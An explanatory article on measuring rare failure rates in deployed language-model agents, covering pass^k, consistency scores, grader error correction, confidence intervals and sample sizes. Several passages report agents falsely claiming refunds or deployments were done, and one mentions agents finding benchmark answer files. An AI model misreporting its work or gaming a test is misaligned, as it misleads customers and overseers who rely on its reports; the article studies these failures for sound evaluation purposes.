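# Measuring rare failure rates in deployed language-model agents

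## What a failure rate is and why a few tries cannot show it

A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over several steps. Companies use them to answer customers, change bookings and write code. An agent's failure rate is the probability that an attempt at its task fails. An agent that fails once in a hundred or once in ten thousand attempts will usually pass a short test, and anyone who later sees the failure will struggle to reproduce it. Measuring a rate that low takes many live runs under controlled conditions, and even a good count of failures does not show what caused them.

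### One request, tried many times

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. To succeed, the agent must make only one change to the shop's database, the return of the bottle, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its reply.

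That request, with the shop's rules and the starting contents of its database, is a case, meaning a fixed task that a tester can try many times. An attempt is one run of the agent on the case, scored as failure or no failure. A session is one continuous conversation or run whose contents the agent can see, and a fresh session starts with no earlier conversation, no stored memory and no leftover changes in the database. At each step the software feeds the model its history, which is the earlier messages, tool results and reasoning. The history, any stored memory and the current condition of files and accounts make up the conversation state. The correct answer here depends on that state, because if Davis had exchanged the chair ten minutes earlier, the shop's rules would forbid the return.

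The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt failed. For the Davis case, it is a program that compares the final database with the one correct version and searches the replies for the two amounts. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a case a "task" and an attempt a "trial". It recommends looking beyond the agent's own words because a booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

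A failure rate also needs a unit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard example of a task in which each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting every step right drops below one half at 69 steps. An agent with a 1% failure rate is therefore tolerable if the rate is per session but nearly useless if it is per step. Similarly, at a failure rate of 0.1% per session, a user who opens twenty sessions has about a 2% chance of at least one failure, provided the sessions are independent.

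### Ten clean tries

A service that handles a million sessions at a failure rate of 0.1% per session produces about 1,000 failures. Yet someone who tried the agent ten times before launch probably saw nothing wrong. Even at a failure rate of 1%, each try succeeds with probability 0.99, so the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. At 0.1% that chance is 99.0%, and at 0.01% it is 99.9%.

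An agent that fails half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten tries in a row, so ten passes are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But they barely distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails once in a hundred tries. Making that distinction takes many more tries, and each halving of the failure rate roughly doubles the number needed.

A tester who does see a failure also gets a poor estimate of the rate. If the true rate is 1%, about one in ten series of ten tries contains a failure, and the measured rate in that series is at least 10%, or ten times the true rate. Short tests therefore tend to make rare failures seem either absent or much more common than they are.

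### What one per cent can mean

Suppose a shop has an excellent count of failures, with 1,000 logged in 100,000 sessions. The failure rate is 1%, but quite different faults could cause it.

A chance failure occurs on some attempts but not others, even when every controllable condition is the same. Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs from the same start can diverge at any step. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Because the model and task are the same within each pair, model ability and task difficulty can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. The paper attributes many of these failures to random draws that led a run off the path that successful runs share.

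A deterministic failure occurs on every attempt that meets a specific condition, however rare that condition is. For example, the exchange tool might reject any order paid for with two gift cards, and the agent might misread the rejection as a confirmation. Only customers with such orders would get a false confirmation, and they would get one every time.

The probability of a state-dependent failure changes with the state of the conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which putting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a public example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved worse over long conversations until Microsoft limited their length.

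The serving system (the servers, routing, caches and numerical software that run the model for users) is a fourth source of variation, because its behavior changes from hour to hour. Rabanser and colleagues name server load as one reason. A busy server processes a different number of requests together, which can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word. A tester who cannot see or control the load will record the result as chance, so what counts as chance depends on what the tester can control.

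Any of the following would put 1,000 failures in the shop's log:

- Every session carries the same 1% risk.
- One customer in a hundred has an order paid for with two gift cards, and the agent fails all of them.
- One session in fifty runs past thirty messages, and half of those long sessions fail.
- The agent fails in every session for about fourteen minutes a day, with customers arriving evenly around the clock.

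The categories can overlap. For example, a failure that one particular history always triggers is deterministic given that history. But the differences between the categories determine how to repair the failure. If every session has an independent 1% risk of failure, a second try reduces the chance that both tries fail to one in ten thousand. Retrying doesn't help the gift-card customers, who also bear all the harm, whereas chance failures spread it across everyone.

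The list also explains why reports of rare failures often go unresolved. An engineer who receives a complaint will typically open a fresh session and retype the customer's last request. If the fault appears only after thirty messages of history, or depended on the state of the server last Tuesday, the request will succeed however often the engineer repeats it, and the engineer will dismiss the complaint as a fluke. To tell the faults apart, the engineer has to make attempts that hold one condition fixed while changing another.

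### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run each case several times often report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed.

The older measure, pass@k, comes from programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to assess Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k suits programming because automatic tests can pick out a program that works, and the failed attempts waste only computing time. A customer whose refund went wrong isn't helped by other runs in which it would have gone right, which is why Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for jobs like customer service. *FIRE* (2026) calls pass@2 "observed reach"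 and pass^2 "observed repeated delivery".

For a single case with failure rate f and independent attempts, pass^k equals (1 − f)^k, and pass@k equals 1 − f^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, whose chance of three successes in a row is about 42%. With a failure rate of 1%, pass^10 is 90.4%, the same figure as for the ten clean tries above. pass@10 differs from 1 by only 10^−20, so pass@k is of almost no use for measuring rare failures.

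Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five attempts and the tester wants to estimate pass^2. Five attempts form ten possible pairs, and six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 6/10, or 0.60. In general, with c successes in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c divided by the number of ways to choose k from n. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. Chen and colleagues warn against the equivalent shortcut for pass@k.

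Both measures are averages over many cases, but pass^k can show differences between cases that the plain success rate cannot. OpenAI's gpt-4o, the best model in the 2024 test by Yao and colleagues, handled about 61% of the shop's cases on one try and about 25% on all eight tries. That drop drew attention as a sign of inconsistency, which it is, but it also shows that the model handled some cases nearly always and others seldom. With a 61% chance on every case, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time.

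*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested twelve models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same success rate, 0.589 and 0.594, but their pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs, was 0.507 and 0.425. Qwen's failures recurred on the same tasks more often than Gemini's did. Across all twelve models, 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

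Even pass^k does not show why an agent fails on some attempts. In the τ-bench runs, another language model played the customer, and its wording changed between attempts. The agent therefore faced a somewhat different conversation history each time, so a low pass^8 could come from chance, sensitivity to the history, or both.

### The Princeton study of repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton University have studied the gap between accuracy and consistency most directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. They set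 the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero on models with that setting, so the remaining variation had to come from other sources, such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models have no temperature setting and ran on their defaults.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the share p of successful runs on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures in five also score 1, by design, because the measure covers only whether the outcome repeats, and accuracy is reported separately. They compare two agents with 60% accuracy. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, so its operator can learn which tasks those are and send the rest to people. The other succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its operator cannot divide the tasks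 this way. The first agent has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04, though with only five runs per task, chance would raise the second agent's measured score to about 0.23 on average.

It matters which version of the study a number comes from, because the formula for consistency changed. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the first version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a consistency range of 30% to 75%. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which carries the current results, the original formula overestimated the spread between runs. Any task with both successes and failures scored zero, so the old figure was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives a range of 0.55 to 0.87, but the increase is not evidence of progress, because the two ranges were calculated differently. The team also blocked several ways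 for agents to find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the answer file.

On the corrected leaderboard, accuracy and consistency are only loosely related. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has an outcome consistency of 0.85. The least accurate, at 16.7%, still has 0.80 because it fails so consistently. The lowest consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Among the newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all improved clearly in accuracy, but their overall reliability rose much less. The reliability score also covers robustness to rewording and faulty tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

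The Princeton paper argues that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before accuracy alone could make these concerns moot. Over a million sessions, those rates mean between 1,000 failures and 10. The paper predicts that each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before, but it more or less acknowledges that this is a hunch, and its experiment could not test it. A task with a 1% failure rate has a 95% chance of passing all five runs and scoring as perfectly consistent. If every task had that rate, all 825 GAIA runs of one model would contain about eight failures, probably on eight different tasks, and each of those tasks would appear to fail one time in five. At a rate of one failure in ten thousand, the 825 runs would most likely contain none.

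## Defining the failure and checking the grader

With counts this small, the measured rate depends heavily on what the tester calls a failure and on how often the grader is wrong. The tester should define failure before the first attempt and measure the grader's errors before trusting any rate.

### From a complaint to a rule

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's agent confirmed a $40 refund that never arrived. A tester could turn the complaint into this rule: an attempt fails if the agent tells the customer it has issued a refund, but the payment records show no refund of the right amount for that order ten minutes after the session ends. The ten minutes allow for slow processing. Two people who apply the rule to the same session should get the same answer. If the tester chose the rule after reading the transcripts, reinterpreting a handful of sessions could double or halve a small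 count. The tester can also check the rule by trying it on the session behind the complaint, which should count as a failure, and on a few sessions that went well.

The rule checks the payment records because agents often report success falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In the airline and retail settings, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have done something it had not. The share varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share was only 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani cautions that one such setting can't show that the checking caused the difference.

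A success message from a tool does not prove that the task was done. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which researchers forged a success response to a request to return an item. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the response and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. The check also has to cover the right object. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reported a production service as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version, and the new one had not started. Of 435 reports they sampled from real programming sessions, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

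Checking only the expected change to the records would miss other failures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that involve images and simulated phone apps. About half of the runs whose final records closely matched the expected ones still failed a fuller review, often because of a wrong detail or an unwanted extra action. A good rule therefore also lists what must stay unchanged.

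### Timeouts, refusals and broken runs

Some attempts neither clearly succeed nor clearly fail, so their scores depend on how the rule defines failure. The table compares the rule above with a broader one, which counts an attempt as a failure if the shop owes the customer a refund and the records don't show one.

| How the attempt ended | False confirmation | Missing refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims a refund that the records lack | failure | failure |
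| Agent refuses, or admits that a tool error stopped it | no failure | failure |
| Time runs out with no refund and no claim | no failure | failure |
| Time runs out after the agent has made the refund | no failure | no failure |
| Test equipment breaks before the agent starts | unscored, run again | unscored, run again |

A test should include how the agent handles tool errors that customers would also encounter. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain computer systems, testers don't score a run that breaks before the agent starts work, and they repeat it. They count every later failure, including damage the agent does to its own environment, so an agent can't get a rerun by breaking things. The grader still inspects the final state after a timeout, which matters because 11.8% of the timed-out runs in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the Terminal-Bench tests, had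 passed.

Automatic retries also need care. The test software for *From Evidence to Action* (2026) retries dropped connections but never an action with consequences. In the shop, retrying such an action could issue a second refund.

These choices barely change the measured failure rate when agents fail half the time, but they can largely determine it when failures are rare. In *SkillsBench* (2026), 78 of 9,396 runs, or 0.8%, ended without a score, nearly all because a command ran too long, and the benchmark counted them as zero. If 10,000 attempts included 50 clear failures and 80 runs like these, counting the 80 as failures would give a failure rate of 1.3%, and leaving them out would give 0.5%. Leaving them out is safe only if they would have failed about as often as the other runs, which is doubtful if the runs that time out tend to be long, troubled ones.

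The tester should report both figures, along with the share of planned attempts that received a score. That share was 99.5% in the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action*, whereas *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors. With 27% missing, a failure rate of 0.5% among the scored runs could mean an overall rate anywhere from 0.4% to 27%. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) has a good safeguard for replacement runs. It selects which runs to count by when they finished and whether they ran properly, never by their scores.

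### Why grader errors swamp rare failures

A program can search the payment records, but a grader has to read the conversation to decide whether the agent told the customer about a refund. In large tests, the grader is usually another language model. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good attempts it passes.

Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 0.5%, and its grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good attempts. In 100,000 attempts there are 500 failures, of which the grader flags 450. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 good attempts, for a total of 1,445 flags. The flagged rate is therefore about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and only about 31% of the flagged attempts are failures. If engineers then cut the true failure rate tenfold, to 0.05%, the flagged rate would fall only to about 1.04%, and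 a tester might conclude that the repair had done little.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, found this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags they checked on a set of test cases were real. They then rewrote the grading instructions to fail only clear violations, chose a judge model for each type of failure and, for most types, required several runs of the judge to agree before raising a flag. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were real.

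A grader that works well when failures are common can still be wrong in most of its flags when failures are rare. The detector that Yang and colleagues built for false claims has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 98%, and 91% of its flags were correct. But their figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. At a failure rate of 0.5%, with the same error rates, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. In the Apple study by Ma and colleagues, the judge caught 54 of the 56 runs that human experts failed, but it also failed 12 of the 44 they passed. That judge is reasonable, if cautious, for agents that succeed less than half the time, but at a failure rate of 0.5%, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

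Low sensitivity causes the opposite error, and an agent that sounds confident can lower a judge's sensitivity. Advani asked five judge models to tell false successes from true ones by reading transcripts. The best AUROC was below 0.65, which means that, given one of each, the judge would rate the false success as more suspicious less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of those judges, was far better at catching failures when Apple used it as a judge. The tasks differ, and Apple's test included failures that the agents admitted. But Apple's judge also saw what had changed in the database and was instructed to trust those records over the agent's claims.

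### Correcting the flagged rate

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let f be the failure rate, p the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and from good attempts that it wrongly flags:

p = Se × f + (1 − Sp) × (1 − f)

Collecting the terms in f gives p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × f, and therefore

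f = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives a failure rate of (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89, or 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether an agent meets a limit on its failure rate by converting that limit into one on the flagged rate. With this grader, a limit of 0.5% becomes 1.445%.

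The formula fails when Se + Sp is close to 1, because the grader then flags good and bad attempts about equally often and the division magnifies small errors. It also gives a negative rate whenever p is below 1 − Sp. If the grader above flagged 0.9% of attempts, the estimate would be −0.1%. A negative estimate means the data can't distinguish the failure rate from zero, but the agent may still fail occasionally.

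A flagged rate of zero is worse, because no correction can recover the missed failures from it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a coffee brand's ordering agent whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. Running known failures through the whole grading system, not just the judge, would expose a fault like that.

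The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same wherever the tester applies them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with biology questions. For one judge, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one model's error rates for both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model is worse. Comparing fresh sessions with long ones carries the same risk, because a grader may miss more in a long transcript. The tester should measure the error rates separately in each condition.

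### Why the error rates need their own intervals

Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Suppose a tester hand-checks 200 good transcripts and finds that the grader wrongly flagged two. The estimated false-flag rate is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval (explained in the next section) runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Putting those limits into the formula with a flagged rate of 1.445% gives a failure rate from zero to about 1.5%, a range that running the agent another million times would not narrow.

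Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. With n graded attempts, m₀ hand-checked good transcripts and m₁ hand-checked failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + f² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When f is 0.5%, (1 − f)² is about 0.99 and f² is 0.000025, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. Their rule for dividing the hand-checking gives about 22 good transcripts for every failure in this example. (They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so anyone borrowing their formulas for failures has to swap the two error rates.)

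Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected model grader beats having people score the same number of random attempts. At a failure rate of 0.5%, their condition requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5% or better, if the two are equal, and few graders are that good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few human labels with many from a judge. For rare failures, though, it is usually better to use the grader as a filter and have people read what it flags.

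### Checking flags and passes by hand

In the example, reading all 1,445 flagged transcripts would identify the 450 real failures and remove the false flags, showing that at least 0.45% of these attempts failed. The other 50 failures are among 98,555 passes, so a random sample of 1,000 passes will probably contain none. Finding none would still show with 95% confidence that the grader missed failures in fewer than 0.3% of passes, which puts the share of failed attempts between 0.45% and about 0.75%. That range is much narrower than the one from 200 hand-checked transcripts, but it requires reading 2,445 transcripts.

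Readers should not know which transcripts the grader flagged, so it makes sense to mix the flagged transcripts with the sampled passes. At least two people should read each transcript. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

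A random sample of passes contains too few failures to measure sensitivity well, so the tester also needs a collection of known failures. MagicSchool's team wrote 570 severe ones, and their final graders caught them all. But one grader had only 12 cases, the fewest of any, and catching all 12 shows only that its sensitivity is above 73.5%. The team also deliberately made the cases unambiguous, so the result doesn't show how many borderline failures the graders miss.

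### Separating grader noise from agent noise

If a tester repeats the whole test and the failure rate changes, either the agent behaved differently or the grader judged similar behavior differently. Grading the same saved transcripts several times shows how much the grader's judgments vary, because the agent's behavior is fixed.

Ma and colleagues measured both the judge's noise and the agent's. They ran the judge three times over fixed transcripts, and the success rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. They also repeated the complete test three times, with a new agent run and a new simulated customer each time, and the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points. Because the complete reruns also include the judge's noise, subtracting its variance should leave the variance from everything else. For GPT-5.4, this leaves a standard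 deviation of about 0.75 points, so by this estimate the judge contributed at least as much variation as the agent. For Kimi, the subtraction gives a negative number, which a variance cannot be. Three runs are too few for this calculation, since the 95% interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the measured value to six times it. The results support the conclusion that both kinds of noise were modest compared with the differences between strong and weak models, but they don't establish which kind is larger. A variation of one percentage point would still be twice a failure rate of 0.5%.

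The overall rate can also stay steady while individual verdicts flip in both directions and cancel out, so a tester should count how many transcripts change verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts when it graded the same items again, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges comparing pairs of answers reversed about 14% of their choices.

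Running a grader repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges that were highly consistent but biased, each in its own direction. Averaging more of their scores made the result more precise but didn't remove the bias. Of these steps, only hand-checking finds such errors.

Once the checks are done, the tester should freeze the grader, including its model version, instructions, settings and code. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the measured pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product itself had not changed. Vendors also withdraw old models, so the tester should save every transcript together with the final state of the accounts and files. If the grader has to change, the new one can then regrade all the old attempts.

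## Choosing the number of attempts

Once the tester has settled on a failure rule and a grader, the number of attempts to run depends on the question. Seeing a 1% failure at least once takes about 300 attempts. Showing that a repair has halved a 1% rate takes nearly 5,000 attempts on each of the old and new versions. The calculations below assume that attempts are independent and that hand-checking has removed the grader's errors. Attempts that tend to fail together, such as those that share a busy server, provide less information than the same number of independent attempts, as a later section explains.

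### Seeing the failure at least once

As with the ten clean tries, n independent attempts with failure rate p all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester sets the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p.

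| Failure rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of a failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If an agent fails on 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of including no failures. Running 299 attempts gives about three failures on average, but there is still a 5% chance of seeing none.

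An engineer investigating a complaint rarely knows the failure rate p, but can estimate a rough minimum from the number of complaints. Some customers never complain, so twelve complaints from 10,000 sessions suggest a rate of at least 0.12%. At that rate, 2,500 attempts should usually reproduce the failure. If they don't, the test has probably left out whatever triggers it.

### What a clean test rules out

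The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate p after n attempts with no failures. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate at which n attempts would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 attempts with no failures and about 0.1% after 3,000. The approximation is poor for very short tests. After ten attempts, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

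The true rate could be anywhere below the bound. For rates around one in a million, the rule requires three million attempts without a failure. A later section covers methods that don't rely on counting.

### Intervals for small counts

When a test produces failures, the tester needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible failure counts. Suppose 1,000 attempts contain three failures. The upper limit is 0.87%, the rate at which three or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is 0.06%, the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

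Most reports instead use the normal approximation, which gives an interval of the measured rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table compares the two methods for 1,000 attempts.

| Failures in 1,000 | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
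| 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% | 0.06% to 0.94% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.38% to 1.62% |

(The exact upper limit for zero failures is about 3.7/n here, not 3/n, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.)

The approximation assumes that the possible counts follow a symmetric bell curve, but their distribution is skewed when the expected count is small, because a count can't go below zero. With one to three failures, the lower limit is negative however many attempts the tester runs. With no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the agent were certain never to fail. If the true rate is 0.1%, 37% of tests of 1,000 attempts will have no failures, so a 95% interval will contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

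Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the approximation's 95% intervals covered the truth 92.5% of the time with 100 attempts. This understates the problem for rare failures, because they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and few were close to zero. They prefer the standard Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. For rare failures, the extra width is worth having. With 1,000 attempts and a true rate just under 0.018%, the Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84%, whereas the exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%. The `binomtest` function in SciPy, a Python library, computes both.

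### Comparing two arms

To find the cause of a failure, testers compare test conditions, called arms, such as a fresh session and a long one. The comparison's false-alarm rate is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and testers usually set it at 5%. Its power is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size when one exists, and testers usually aim for 80%.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 times its standard error, which is the typical size of its random variation. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, this requires the following number of attempts in each arm:

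n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates to tell apart | Attempts per arm | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 | 3 and 14 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,700 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

Detecting a doubling takes roughly 70 failures in total whatever the rate, so rarer failures require more attempts. The formula also relies on the normal approximation, so a careful tester would apply the standard correction for small counts, which raises the first two figures to about 330 and 2,500.

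A quick check on a finished comparison needs only the failure counts. If the two arms are the same size and have the same true failure rate, each failure is equally likely to occur in either arm. With five failures in total, all five land in the same arm about 6% of the time. With six, this happens about 3% of the time, so if one arm has no failures, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

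In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave programming agents the same machine-learning job many times. With a larger model, 12 of 156 runs broke the rules or delivered code that didn't work, against 6 of 156 with a smaller model. If the models were equally reliable, each of the 18 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. The proper calculation, Fisher's exact test, gives 22%. They rightly declined to call the larger model less reliable. If the true rates were the ones they measured, they would have needed about 570 runs per model to detect the difference with 80% power.

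Testing both versions of an agent on the same cases can make a comparison more sensitive, provided the analysis keeps the pairs together. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 10. If no case fails under both, the split is 20 to 10, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If eight cases fail under both, they don't help show which version is better. The remaining split is 12 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Jarmak (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Pairing helps when certain cases are prone to fail, but does almost nothing when every case carries the same small risk.

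Jarmak also advises writing down the smallest difference that would change a decision, then making the test large enough to detect it. If a team would delay a launch over a 2% failure rate but not over 1.2%, its test doesn't need to distinguish 1% from 1.2%. A test too small to reliably detect the chosen difference should lead to no verdict, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that the arms are equal.

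### More cases or more attempts per case

A budget of 1,000 attempts could cover 1,000 cases once each or ten cases a hundred times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M cases with N attempts each, the variance of the measured average rate is

τ²/M + w/(M × N)

Here τ² is the variance of the true failure rates between cases, and w is the chance variation between attempts at the same case, calculated as the average of f(1 − f) over cases, where f is a case's failure rate. Adding cases shrinks both terms, while adding attempts per case shrinks only the second.

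The effect depends on how an overall failure rate of 1% arises. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three ways of allocating 1,000 attempts.

| Source of the 1% rate | 1,000 cases, 1 attempt each | 100 cases, 10 each | 10 cases, 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case fails 1% of the time | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| One case in ten fails 10% of the time | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
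| One case in a hundred always fails | 0.31 | 0.99 | 3.15 |

The last row describes the customers who paid with two gift cards. A test of ten cases has a 90% chance of including none of them, and then even a thousand attempts without a failure provide no information about the fault. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which holds for the average of those ten cases but not for the shop's customers.

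Treating repeated attempts as new cases makes a result look more certain than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, drawing the tasks' true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025.

For the overall rate, then, one attempt on each of many cases is never worse, if new cases cost nothing. But someone has to write each case, set up its accounts and check its grader. If preparing a case costs C and an attempt costs A, the best number of attempts per case is

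√((C/A) × (w/τ²))

In the table's middle row, w is ten times τ². If preparing a case takes as many resources as 40 attempts, the best number of attempts per case is √(40 × 10) = 20. In the bottom row, w is zero, so a second attempt at the same case is always wasted for this purpose.

A tester investigating one complaint, however, needs to repeat that request many times, rather than try other cases, to learn whether it always fails or fails by chance. Repeats are also the only way to distinguish the table's three rows, since a single attempt per case produces about ten failures in 1,000 in each. A sensible plan is to try many cases once and then repeat those that failed. The estimate of each case's failure rate should exclude that first failure, because the case was chosen for having failed.

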